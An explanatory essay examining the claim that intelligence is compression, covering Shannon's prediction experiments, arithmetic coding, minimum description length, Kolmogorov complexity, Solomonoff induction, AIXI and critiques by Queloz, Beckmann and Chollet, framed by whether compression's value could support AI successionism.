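# Intelligence as compression, and whether it makes compression valuable in itself

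## Prediction, codes and shortest descriptions

Compressing data means re-encoding it in fewer bits. Some computer scientists have long held that compression is central to intelligence, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 1998 onwards suggesting that the two are fundamentally equivalent. The compression thesis is the claim that intelligence is, or essentially is, the ability to compress data. Whether the thesis is true is a question of fact, and showing that it is would still leave open the question of value, which is whether compression is therefore good in itself.

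The question of value matters most to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gaining momentum, and notes that even successionists who oppose human torment and destruction remain open to replacement. Successionists need to explain what would make the successor valuable, because without an explanation the replacement is simply the loss of humanity. Jan Kulveit, a critic, complains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that arguments for the moral standing of AI successors often avoid this question. Greater intelligence is an obvious answer, and if intelligence is compression, it can be measured in bits.

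### Lossless compression and Shannon's twins

A computer stores a text, a photograph or a recording as a string of zeros and ones. A compressor is a program that turns this string into a shorter one. The compression is lossless if a matching program, the decompressor, can recover every bit of the original. ZIP compression is lossless, but the compression in JPEG photographs and MP3 recordings usually is not, because it saves space by dropping detail that people are unlikely to notice.

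The connection between lossless compression and prediction is easy to see in an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and told them the correct letter after each wrong guess. He then wrote out the passage again, with a dash for each letter the person had guessed and the actual letter for each one they had missed. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly, so most of this "reduced text" consisted of dashes.

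The whole passage can be recovered from the reduced text, even though dashes replace most of its letters. Suppose the subject has an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses, and give the twin only the reduced text. The twin can fill in each dash by guessing, since the subject guessed those letters correctly, and can read the remaining letters from the text. Together, the subject and the twin act as a lossless compressor and decompressor. Shannon also showed how to replace the twin with a list. The subject guesses in advance which letter follows every possible run of letters, up to some fixed length, and the sender and receiver each get a copy of the guesses.

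In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, 79 needed one guess and only eight needed more than five. Because most of the counts are 1s, the sequence of counts takes few bits to encode. From experiments of this kind, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries on the order of one bit per letter for a reader who knows the previous hundred letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, the figure would be 4.7 bits.

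### What a prediction costs in bits

Shannon's subject named one letter at a time, but a predictive model gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. An outcome given probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so an even chance takes one bit, a one-in-four chance takes two, and a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten.

The code needs this many bits because short codewords are scarce. If the single digit 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can begin with 0, or the decoder could not tell where one ends and the next begins. That rules out half of all possible codewords. In *Symbol Codes*, a chapter of a textbook on information theory, MacKay (2003) compares choosing codewords to shopping on a fixed budget of 1, where a codeword of length *l* uses 2⁻ˡ. Messages are shortest on average when each outcome's share of the budget equals its probability *p*. Setting 2⁻ˡ equal to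 *p* gives a length of −log₂ *p*. No lossless code can do better on average, by Shannon's source coding theorem, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) take as their starting point in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

A small example shows how prediction affects the length of an encoded message. Take an alphabet of four symbols, A, B, C and D, and the message AABA. Without prediction, each symbol takes two bits and the message takes eight. A good predictor gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. A bad predictor gives D 1/2, C 1/4, and A and B 1/8 each.

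| Symbol | Good predictor: probability | Bits | Bad predictor: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole message | 1/32 | 5 | 1/4096 | 12 |

Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities along the message into a sum of bits. The good predictor saves three bits over plain storage, and the bad one adds four. A predictor that gave A a probability of zero would be even worse, because A would then need infinitely many bits and no code based on that predictor could carry the message.

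### Arithmetic coding

A symbol with probability 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by giving the whole message a single codeword, which it finds by narrowing an interval of numbers.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the four symbols in proportion to the good predictor's probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, C gets 0.75 to 0.875, and D gets the rest. The first symbol of the message is A, so the encoder keeps 0 to 0.5. It divides each interval it keeps in the same proportions, so the second A leaves 0 to 0.25, the B leaves 0.125 to 0.1875, and the final A leaves 0.125 to 0.15625. The encoder then sends just enough binary digits to place a number inside this last interval, whatever digits follow. Here it sends five digits, 00100.

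The decoder contains the same predictor and so makes the same divisions. The digits 00100 stand for the number 0.125, which lies in A's part of the first two divisions, B's part of the third and A's part of the fourth. If the decoder also has the message's length or an end marker, it can stop there with AABA. The probabilities can change at each step and depend on everything that has come before, provided that the encoder and decoder compute them identically.

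The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, 1/32 in the example, and a narrower interval takes more digits to specify. In general, the code is within two bits of the ideal length, −log₂ of that product. This overhead applies once per message, regardless of length. Delétang and colleagues illustrate the method with the four-letter string "AIXI" and a predictor for a three-letter alphabet. Their final interval runs from about 0.322 to 0.341. The ideal length is roughly 5.7 bits, and their code takes 7, compared with 32 for the same string as ordinary text. Computers also lose some precision to rounding, but the effect is negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

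A large language model is a predictor of this sort. Given some text, it produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). In the first and longest stage of training, engineers adjust the model to lower its log-loss, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each actual next token. The same formula gives code length. Delétang and colleagues conclude that standard language model training already optimizes for maximum compression, although hardly anyone uses the models to store files. Huang and colleagues rely on the same equivalence when they measure models in bits per character. They divide by characters because different models split text into different tokens, so bits per token can't be compared between models.

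### From a compressor back to a predictor

Code lengths can also be converted back into probabilities. If a code of *l* bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ˡ, then any compressor contains implicit predictions, even one whose designer never thought about probability. One can extract them by compressing the text so far, compressing it again with each possible next symbol added, and measuring the increase in length. The fewer bits a symbol adds, the higher its implied probability.

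Suppose a compressor encodes AAB in 4 bits, AABA in 5, AABB in 6, and AABC and AABD in 7 each. Appending A, B, C and D adds 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the good predictor's in the table. Real file compressors give less neat figures because lengths are whole numbers of bits or bytes, and one has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

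Delétang and colleagues tried this on gzip, a widely used file compressor. They gave it a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords and drew the next hundred bytes from its implied probabilities. The result was close to gibberish, while the same procedure with the language model Chinchilla 70B produced readable sentences about life peers. Part of the reason is that gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references, and a method that looks ahead one byte at a time misses the savings on longer strings. The researchers point out that a good compression rate doesn't strongly guarantee good generated text. The equivalence is only between two scores, code length and log-loss, on data already supplied.

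### Paying for the model

The bit counts so far have not included the predictor, because the decoder already had a copy, just as Shannon's twin already guessed the same way. If the decoder has no copy, the sender has to transmit one, and the number of bits this takes is called the model cost.

The length of a two-part code is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The second part encodes the residual, which is whatever the model failed to predict. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the smallest total length.

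A record of 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads, takes 1,000 bits to store at one bit per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 469 bits, plus around seven to state the 0.9 to two decimal places, for a total of 476. A rival model could list the entire sequence and give it a probability of 1. This leaves no residual, but the list itself takes 1,000 bits, so the model saves nothing. The principle thus penalises overfitting, which is fitting a model to the accidents of one set of data. A longer model is better only if it removes more bits from the residual than it adds to the model's description.

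For language models, counting the size of the model changes the result greatly. At two bytes per parameter, the standard that Delétang and colleagues use, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while each of their test datasets is one gigabyte. They report results both with and without the model's size. Huang and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it becomes negligible when the same model compresses enough data. Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters at all. The sender transmits the training program instead, and the decoder trains an identical model step by step as it recovers the data. This compresses better with very large networks, but both the sender and the decoder have to carry out the training. A claim that a model compresses text to a tenth of its size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it takes the model's size or the repeated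 training into account.

### The shortest possible description

A two-part code still depends on which models one considers. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, among others, removed this restriction by allowing any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs that string on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The first million digits of π also have very low complexity, although an ordinary file compressor would detect no regularity in them beyond the fact that they are digits.

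Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching computers changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string by at most a constant. This hardly matters for long strings, but for a string of twenty bits the constant can be far larger than the complexity itself, which is then of little use as a measure. Delétang and colleagues note that using Kolmogorov complexity as the code length, and turning lengths into probabilities as above, leads to Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that weighs every possible program.

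No lossless program can shorten all data. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, and different strings need different codes, so at least one string of every length has no shorter description. Whatever the method, fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A string of fair coin tosses is therefore almost certain to be incompressible, with a Kolmogorov complexity about equal to its length. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, gzip left random data at 100.0% of its original size and Chinchilla 70B brought it to 100.8%. Three small models that the researchers had trained only on Wikipedia text roughly doubled it, to between 195% and 224%, because they kept assigning high probabilities to patterns that were not there. Compression works on texts and photographs because they belong to a tiny, very regular fraction of all possible strings.

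Another drawback of the shortest description is that no general procedure can find it. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. One could then build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds one million bits. The counting argument shows that such a string exists. The larger program needs perhaps a thousand extra bits, so it is about 101,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist. Making it longer would not help, because one could raise the threshold, and writing a larger number takes very few extra bits.

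We can still approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above. The combined length of any compressed file and its decompressor is an upper limit, and a better compressor lowers it. But there is no general way to confirm that the limit is the true minimum. We would have to run every shorter program to see what it prints, and some of those programs never stop, with no general method for telling which. Every practical measurement of compression therefore shows only what a particular compressor has achieved.

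### What valuing compression could mean

A person who considers compression valuable in itself could have any of four things in mind. Suppose an astronomer has a table of a planet's positions that takes up a million bits, and then discovers the law of the orbit. The law and the small remaining errors together take up 50,000 bits.

The valuable thing might be a simple world, one that a short program could generate. This kind of simplicity does not require a mind, since the planet followed its orbit before anyone recorded it. An empty universe would presumably be simpler than one with planets.

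It might instead be a short encoding in some mind. The compression level is the length of an observer's current encoding of its data, which is now 50,000 bits for the astronomer. A machine with the law built in would start at the same level without having learned anything.

The value might instead lie in making the encoding shorter. Compression progress is how much an observer's encoding shortens as the observer learns, and the astronomer's has shortened by 950,000 bits. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has built a theory of curiosity and beauty on this quantity. But once the astronomer knows the law, almost no further progress is possible on the same table, even though the encoding stays just as short.

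Finally, someone could value the ability to shorten encodings, which the astronomer used to find the law. An astronomer still has this ability when she is asleep or when her instruments record only random noise, though she makes no progress in either case. The compression thesis identifies intelligence with this ability, so a successionist who argues from the superior intelligence of machines would still need a separate argument for the value of each of the other three: simple worlds, short encodings and making discoveries.

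## The view that intelligence is compression

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as k runs from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People choose 10 because "add 2" is the simpler rule, and they get a mark for it. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, is an important part of intelligent behaviour.

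Supporters of the compression thesis make this observation precise. They measure simplicity by the length of a program, prove that a predictor that favours short programs can learn any pattern a computer could produce, and then give that predictor goals.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, published the central idea in 1964. It rests on a quantity M(x), which gives a starting probability to every string x of zeros and ones:

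M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused digits to the end of a shorter one. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes M(x) equivalently as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when each digit of its program is chosen by tossing a fair coin. Ten tosses produce a particular ten-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so a given short program is far more likely to come up than a given long one.

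The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose the data so far are eight 1s, and suppose for simplicity that only two programs fit them, though the real sum contains infinitely many. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other is 17 bits long and prints eight 1s followed by endless 0s. The shorter program counts 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so the probability of another 1 is 128/129, or about 99.2%. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits and drops out of the sum, leaving only the longer one. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter describes this method as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits.

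This method, known as Solomonoff induction, also works when outcomes are partly random. Some programs in the sum contain a rule for calculating probabilities and a code for the outcomes that occurred, much like the two-part codes of the previous section. Given the record of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the predictor learns to give heads a probability of about 60%, which is the best it can do because the flips are otherwise random.

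### A limit on total error

Suppose that a process μ (mu) generates the data and that a computer could calculate its probabilities. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that does so. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictor's errors then have a finite total, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states as follows:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

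The error at each step is the difference between the predictor's probability for a 0 and the true probability. The total is the sum of the squared errors over infinitely many steps, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce. The limit holds up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a version without the division by 2, because it counts the errors on both symbols.

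The proof is an argument about compression. The programs that encode μ together with particular outcomes guarantee that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), the probability that μ gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that compressing the data with M takes at most K(μ) bits more than compressing them with μ, however long the data are. An error of size *d* in a predicted probability adds at least 2*d*²/ln 2 bits, or about 2.9*d*², to the expected code length. Since the total added length cannot exceed K(μ) bits, the total squared error cannot exceed K(μ) ln 2/2, which is Solomonoff's limit.

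If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average such errors can occur at most about 35,000 times in an infinite sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on a sequence without randomness, such as the digits of π. When the process is random, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes, and Solomonoff's makes more. But the number of extra mistakes grows only with the square root of the number of unavoidable ones, so as a share of all guesses it shrinks towards zero.

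This guarantee is strong because a single predictor achieves it for every computable process, with no advance information about which process generates the data. The computability assumption is also weaker than it sounds. It applies to the probabilities rather than the outcomes, so it allows for coin tosses, and Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics violates it. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that even when a process is not computable, M does as well as any computable predictor that averages over a set of models, up to a constant.

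The guarantee is strong only if K(μ) is small. Hutter believes the universe as a whole has a very short description, but says in the interview that a part of it may not. A short program can print every possible 500-page book, whereas a library holding only some of those books takes far more information to describe. Similarly, an observer on Earth has data from only one part of the universe. The guarantee also limits only the total error, not how late errors can occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* includes a case in which the total bound "quite uselessly" allows up to a million errors. A sharper bound, based on the complexity that remains after the first observation, shows that the predictor makes only a small, fixed number of errors in that case.

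M is also impossible to compute exactly, so a real system can only approximate it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to M on average over all environments, while its total error in a particular environment grows exponentially with that environment's complexity. The proof uses a predictor that differs from M only after histories that are very unlikely overall but certain to occur in one environment, so it makes repeated errors there. Solomonoff's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to a neural network that predicts well on average.

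### AIXI

A weather forecaster can predict rain without affecting it, but a driver's choices change what the driver sees next. Hutter holds that active tasks such as playing games "cannot be reduced to induction systems". His idealised agent, AIXI, therefore combines Solomonoff's predictions with a method of planning.

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. Each possible environment is a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. If the agent's life ends at cycle *m*, then at cycle *k* it chooses this action:

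```
aₖ  =  arg max   Σ   ···  max   Σ    (rₖ + ··· + rₘ)  ·  Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
          aₖ    oₖrₖ       aₘ  oₘrₘ                       q
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum, which handles prediction, is Solomonoff's prior again, adapted to an agent that acts. It covers every program *q* that would respond to the agent's actions with the observations and rewards received so far, followed by one imagined future. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima run through all possible futures. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the best action available at that point. The "arg max" then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter compares the procedure to looking ahead in chess, except that a chess player assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages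 over the possible replies.

Looking ahead matters because the best action may bring no reward at first. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each cycle. Climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, even though the ride down in the next cycle earns sixteen times as much as resting in that cycle would.

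An example shows how the two parts of the formula work together. Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can press either of two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. In the first program's environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second program's environment, the left button gives 0 and the right gives 3. The second program is two bits longer, so it counts a quarter as much as the first, and the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 10 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 2 and AIXI would press it, even though the probabilities would be the same. The theory does not specify what should be rewarded.

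The mathematical results for AIXI are weaker than those for prediction. Its predictions converge on the true probabilities, but Hutter shows that no agent can have a general guarantee on reward like the one for a predictor's losses. An agent's wrong action may permanently cut it off from later rewards, whereas a predictor's wrong guess does not affect what comes next. In 2003 Hutter said he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He did prove that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

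AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, outperforms any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most time *t* per cycle. But its own computing time is on the order of *t* · 2ˡ, and 2ˡ is about 10³⁰ even for programs of 100 bits.

### From achieving goals to compressing well

Legg and Hutter use the same ingredients to define intelligence. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is a score for an agent π (pi), which they call its universal intelligence:

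Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and the rewards never add up to more than 1. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal is part of the environment. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 30 bits has a weight of less than a billionth. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

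Compression enters the formal definition, though not the informal one, because the agent starts out ignorant of its environment. It has to learn from experience what its actions lead to, and many hypotheses will fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent favours the simpler ones, and they weight the environments so that agents gain on average by doing so. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, predicts using Solomonoff's method, and those predictions also give the shortest codes that any general method could achieve, up to a constant.

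They use a story to defend emphasizing good inference rather than success. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible person says "yes" to the thirteenth without hesitation, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter would still call the first person more intelligent.

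The website for the Hutter Prize, Hutter's contest to compress part of Wikipedia, has a shorter version of the argument. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, better compression means better prediction, and an agent has to predict well to act well. The page adds that an ideal compressor would find every regularity in the data, and so do at least as well as any specialised learning method.

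AIXI's perfect score mostly reflects how Legg and Hutter built their measure. They derived it from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. The measure weights environments by 2^(−K), and AIXI's prior gives them essentially the same weights. If the measure used other weights, a different agent would come first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, an objection discussed in the next section.

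An agent can also earn high reward in some environments without predicting them well. Legg and Hutter describe one with very complex behaviour that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent can do perfectly without acting or understanding the environment. The argument from goals to compression therefore applies to performance across many environments, where an agent that cannot predict will usually do poorly. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

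### Theories, understanding and the detective novel

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, another founder of the theory of program length, reached a similar view by thinking about science. Chaitin (2003) treats a scientific theory as a program whose output is the experimental data. If no program is substantially smaller than the data, the data have no theory and nobody can comprehend them. *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) traces the idea to Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that if theories may be as complicated as we like, there is always a theory. For example, some polynomial fits any finite list of numbers, so a formula can continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. A theory explains something only if it is shorter than what it explains. Chaitin's slogan is "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) takes it as the motto of a tradition in computer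 science.

In his interview, Hutter goes almost as far, saying he sees no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. When Fridman asks whether all human endeavour is a kind of compression, Hutter agrees about science but says "not all of humanity maybe". Even within science, he counts making sense of collected data as compression, but designing experiments, which involves choosing what data to collect, as decision-making.

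Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, applied the idea to language models in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise the argument, an accurate prediction requires some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in that particular story. General knowledge of English, or of how such books tend to end, isn't enough to identify the culprit.

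Sutskever claims that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses text very well therefore has to represent the people and events that produced it. He supports this with an early OpenAI experiment, in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The experiment shows that a network can learn something about meaning from prediction, but not how much of the world it has to represent to reach a given prediction score.

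If the detective novel has ten equally likely suspects, a model that has not followed the plot needs about 3.3 bits to encode the murderer's name. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a 90% probability needs about 0.15 bits. If the novel has half a million characters and takes about one bit for each, the solution saves roughly three bits out of 500,000. A model that understands the plot would also save bits on many other lines, such as dialogue and descriptions of characters' reactions. But two models can have almost the same overall code length even if only one of them can name the murderer. Sutskever's argument is therefore strongest for compression so good that it requires even savings this small.

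In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, Sutskever disputes the view that a model trained to predict human writing can at best equal the humans who wrote it. He suggests that if the model is good enough, one can ask it what a person with exceptional insight and ability would do.

### Four strengths of the thesis

Claims about intelligence and compression vary in strength, and this affects whether compression is valuable in itself. If intelligence and compression are the same thing, compression has whatever value intelligence has. If compression is only a measure of intelligence, it may not have that value, just as an exam mark can measure knowledge without being worth anything in itself.

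| Strength | Claim | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Intelligence, or understanding, is compression | Matt Mahoney, about general intelligence; Chaitin, about understanding; Hutter in the Lex Fridman Podcast, about understanding |
| Necessary condition | Nothing can be highly intelligent without compressing well | Hutter, since any agent needs to predict in order to act well |
| Sufficient condition | Whatever compresses well enough is intelligent, or understands | The Human Knowledge Compression Contest, about AI; Sutskever, about understanding |
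| Useful measure | Better compression indicates greater intelligence | Hutter, about compression ratios; Sutskever, about prediction error as a measure of understanding |

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who helped to establish the Hutter Prize, states most plainly that intelligence and compression are the same thing. *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006), an online discussion named after one of Mahoney's headings, quotes his argument that Hutter had proved that finding a rational agent's best behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. David Kinny, another participant, objected that Hutter's paper of 2000 never mentions compression. He accepted that an agent that knew the true probabilities could both maximise its reward and compress its observations optimally. But two achievements are not the same merely because the same knowledge makes both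 possible. Mahoney replied that the prize had the more modest purpose of improving language models.

The formula for AIXI supports Kinny. Two agents with identical predictions and opposite rewards would compress their observations equally well but behave in opposite ways, and a predictor with neither rewards nor a planner would not act at all. Someone who thinks intelligence is compression could answer that only the prediction part counts as intelligence, and that rewards just direct it. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires goals. They briefly consider an agent that is intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any goal, but set it aside because nobody could observe its intelligence. The contest page likewise lists compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence.

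Whether intelligence requires compression depends on what counts as compressing. Philosophers have imagined a machine that answers every question from a huge table prepared in advance. Legg and Hutter are willing to call such a machine intelligent if it performs well, however wasteful its design. Its answers might fit the world as closely as a good predictor's, but once we count the size of the table, it has compressed nothing. The computer scientist David Dowe disagreed and argued that a test of intelligence should require a compressed representation of the subject matter, precisely to exclude such tables. An actual agent with limited memory cannot store an answer for every situation, so it has to rely on regularities.

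The contest page is the most direct in treating compression as sufficient for intelligence, claiming that "Lossless compression implies AI". Legg and Hutter are more cautious in their survey of intelligence tests. They report the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily translate into a general-purpose AI, and add that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world that would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. Sutskever makes a narrower claim, inferring understanding from compression but not useful behaviour. He told Huang that learning to predict text does not specify how a model should behave, and that making it truthful and helpful takes a second stage of training.

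The claim that compression is a useful measure needs the least support. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever says that it is hard to define what it means for a network to understand, but easy to measure and reduce its error in predicting the next word. Hutter tells Fridman that language models that compress text better tend to do better at other tasks, and that the correlation is imperfect but good enough to guide research. This correlation could hold even if all three stronger claims were false.

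## The view that compression is only part or a sign of intelligence

Critics of the compression thesis generally accept that intelligent systems tend to compress well, but they dispute whether compression makes those systems intelligent. A doctor who understands a disease can usually describe it briefly, but the brief description may be only a product of that understanding.

### Kepler and the stenographer

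The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended the thesis as an account of understanding in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation of it and a process for using that representation which together generate useful information from a shorter description. For example, someone who knows the formula for compound interest can work out any balance from one line of symbols. Someone who has memorised a table of balances has to remember far more, and can't work out the balance for an interest rate that isn't in the table.

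Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same thing. They compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also shorten the records by using shorthand and abbreviating recurring terms. Both methods compress the data, but only Kepler's laws let us predict where Venus will be next month.

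They argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves the relations between its parts. A novice driver may know the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". A mechanic knows that fluid from the radiator cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and so can work out what would happen in a case the rule does not cover. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and a person does not need to store separately what they can predict. Compression is therefore a consequence of the model, which Queloz and Beckmann call its "representational shadow".

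A supporter of the thesis can reply that the stenographer is just a poor compressor, and that a good enough one would have to find Kepler's laws. Shorthand might halve the length of Brahe's records, but the laws plus the remaining errors take up far fewer bits. The saving grows with every new observation, since the laws need to be stated only once.

The reply explains why Kepler's compression is better, but that explanation depends on how Brahe wrote down his data. If he had recorded each position in long-winded prose, most of the bits would be in the wording, and the stenographer could save more bits than Kepler. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different regularities can shorten the same data, so the length of a code doesn't reveal which regularities the compressor has found.

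They use the same point to answer a familiar objection, that a program can turn a novel into a .zip file without understanding it. Such a program looks for repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it can crudely predict what comes next, which is why Delétang and colleagues could generate text from gzip. The patterns it finds are real, but they are in strings of characters, not in the lives of the people in the novel. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one should always ask which structure a compressor has captured. For a language model, that structure might be superficial word frequencies, the grammar of English, or the events that the text describes.

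Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a model that is sensitive to a domain's structure and makes it possible to predict and compress the domain's data. A drawback of this answer is that a .zip program then seems to have a very slight understanding of character strings, which many people would find odd. But Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as a matter of degree, and their definition preserves much of the original thesis, since nobody could understand a subject without being able to compress data about it.

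A shorter theory is not always more useful. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives using only the Sheffer stroke (↑), which means "not both". This reduces the vocabulary to one connective, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements grow much more. Queloz and Beckmann point out that in everyday reasoning, the extra work of using the shorter theory outweighs the benefit of its brevity. For someone studying the foundations of logic, however, the reduction is a real discovery.

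They also argue that people prefer short theories partly for social reasons. An expert needs to show competence quickly to earn trust, and a teacher has limited time to pass on a subject. A machine trained only to predict faces neither pressure, so it can end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which an enormous model predicts very well but nobody can explain it.

### Learning and finished compressors

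A chess program that plays brilliantly may be unable to learn draughts. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is not skill but efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition compares what a system can do after learning with what it started with and what it had to see on the way. Leaving out the weights for how valuable each task is, he summarises a task's contribution as:

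skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet defines the last three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity and expresses each as a share of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the system's initial state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Priors are the share already built into the system. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training.

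Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and 600 of those bits are missing in this sense, so the difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with 100 relevant bits and needs 300 more from experience, so its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A slower learner also starts with 100 relevant bits and reaches the same skill, but it has to see some of the information repeatedly and uses 700 bits of experience. Its ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task.

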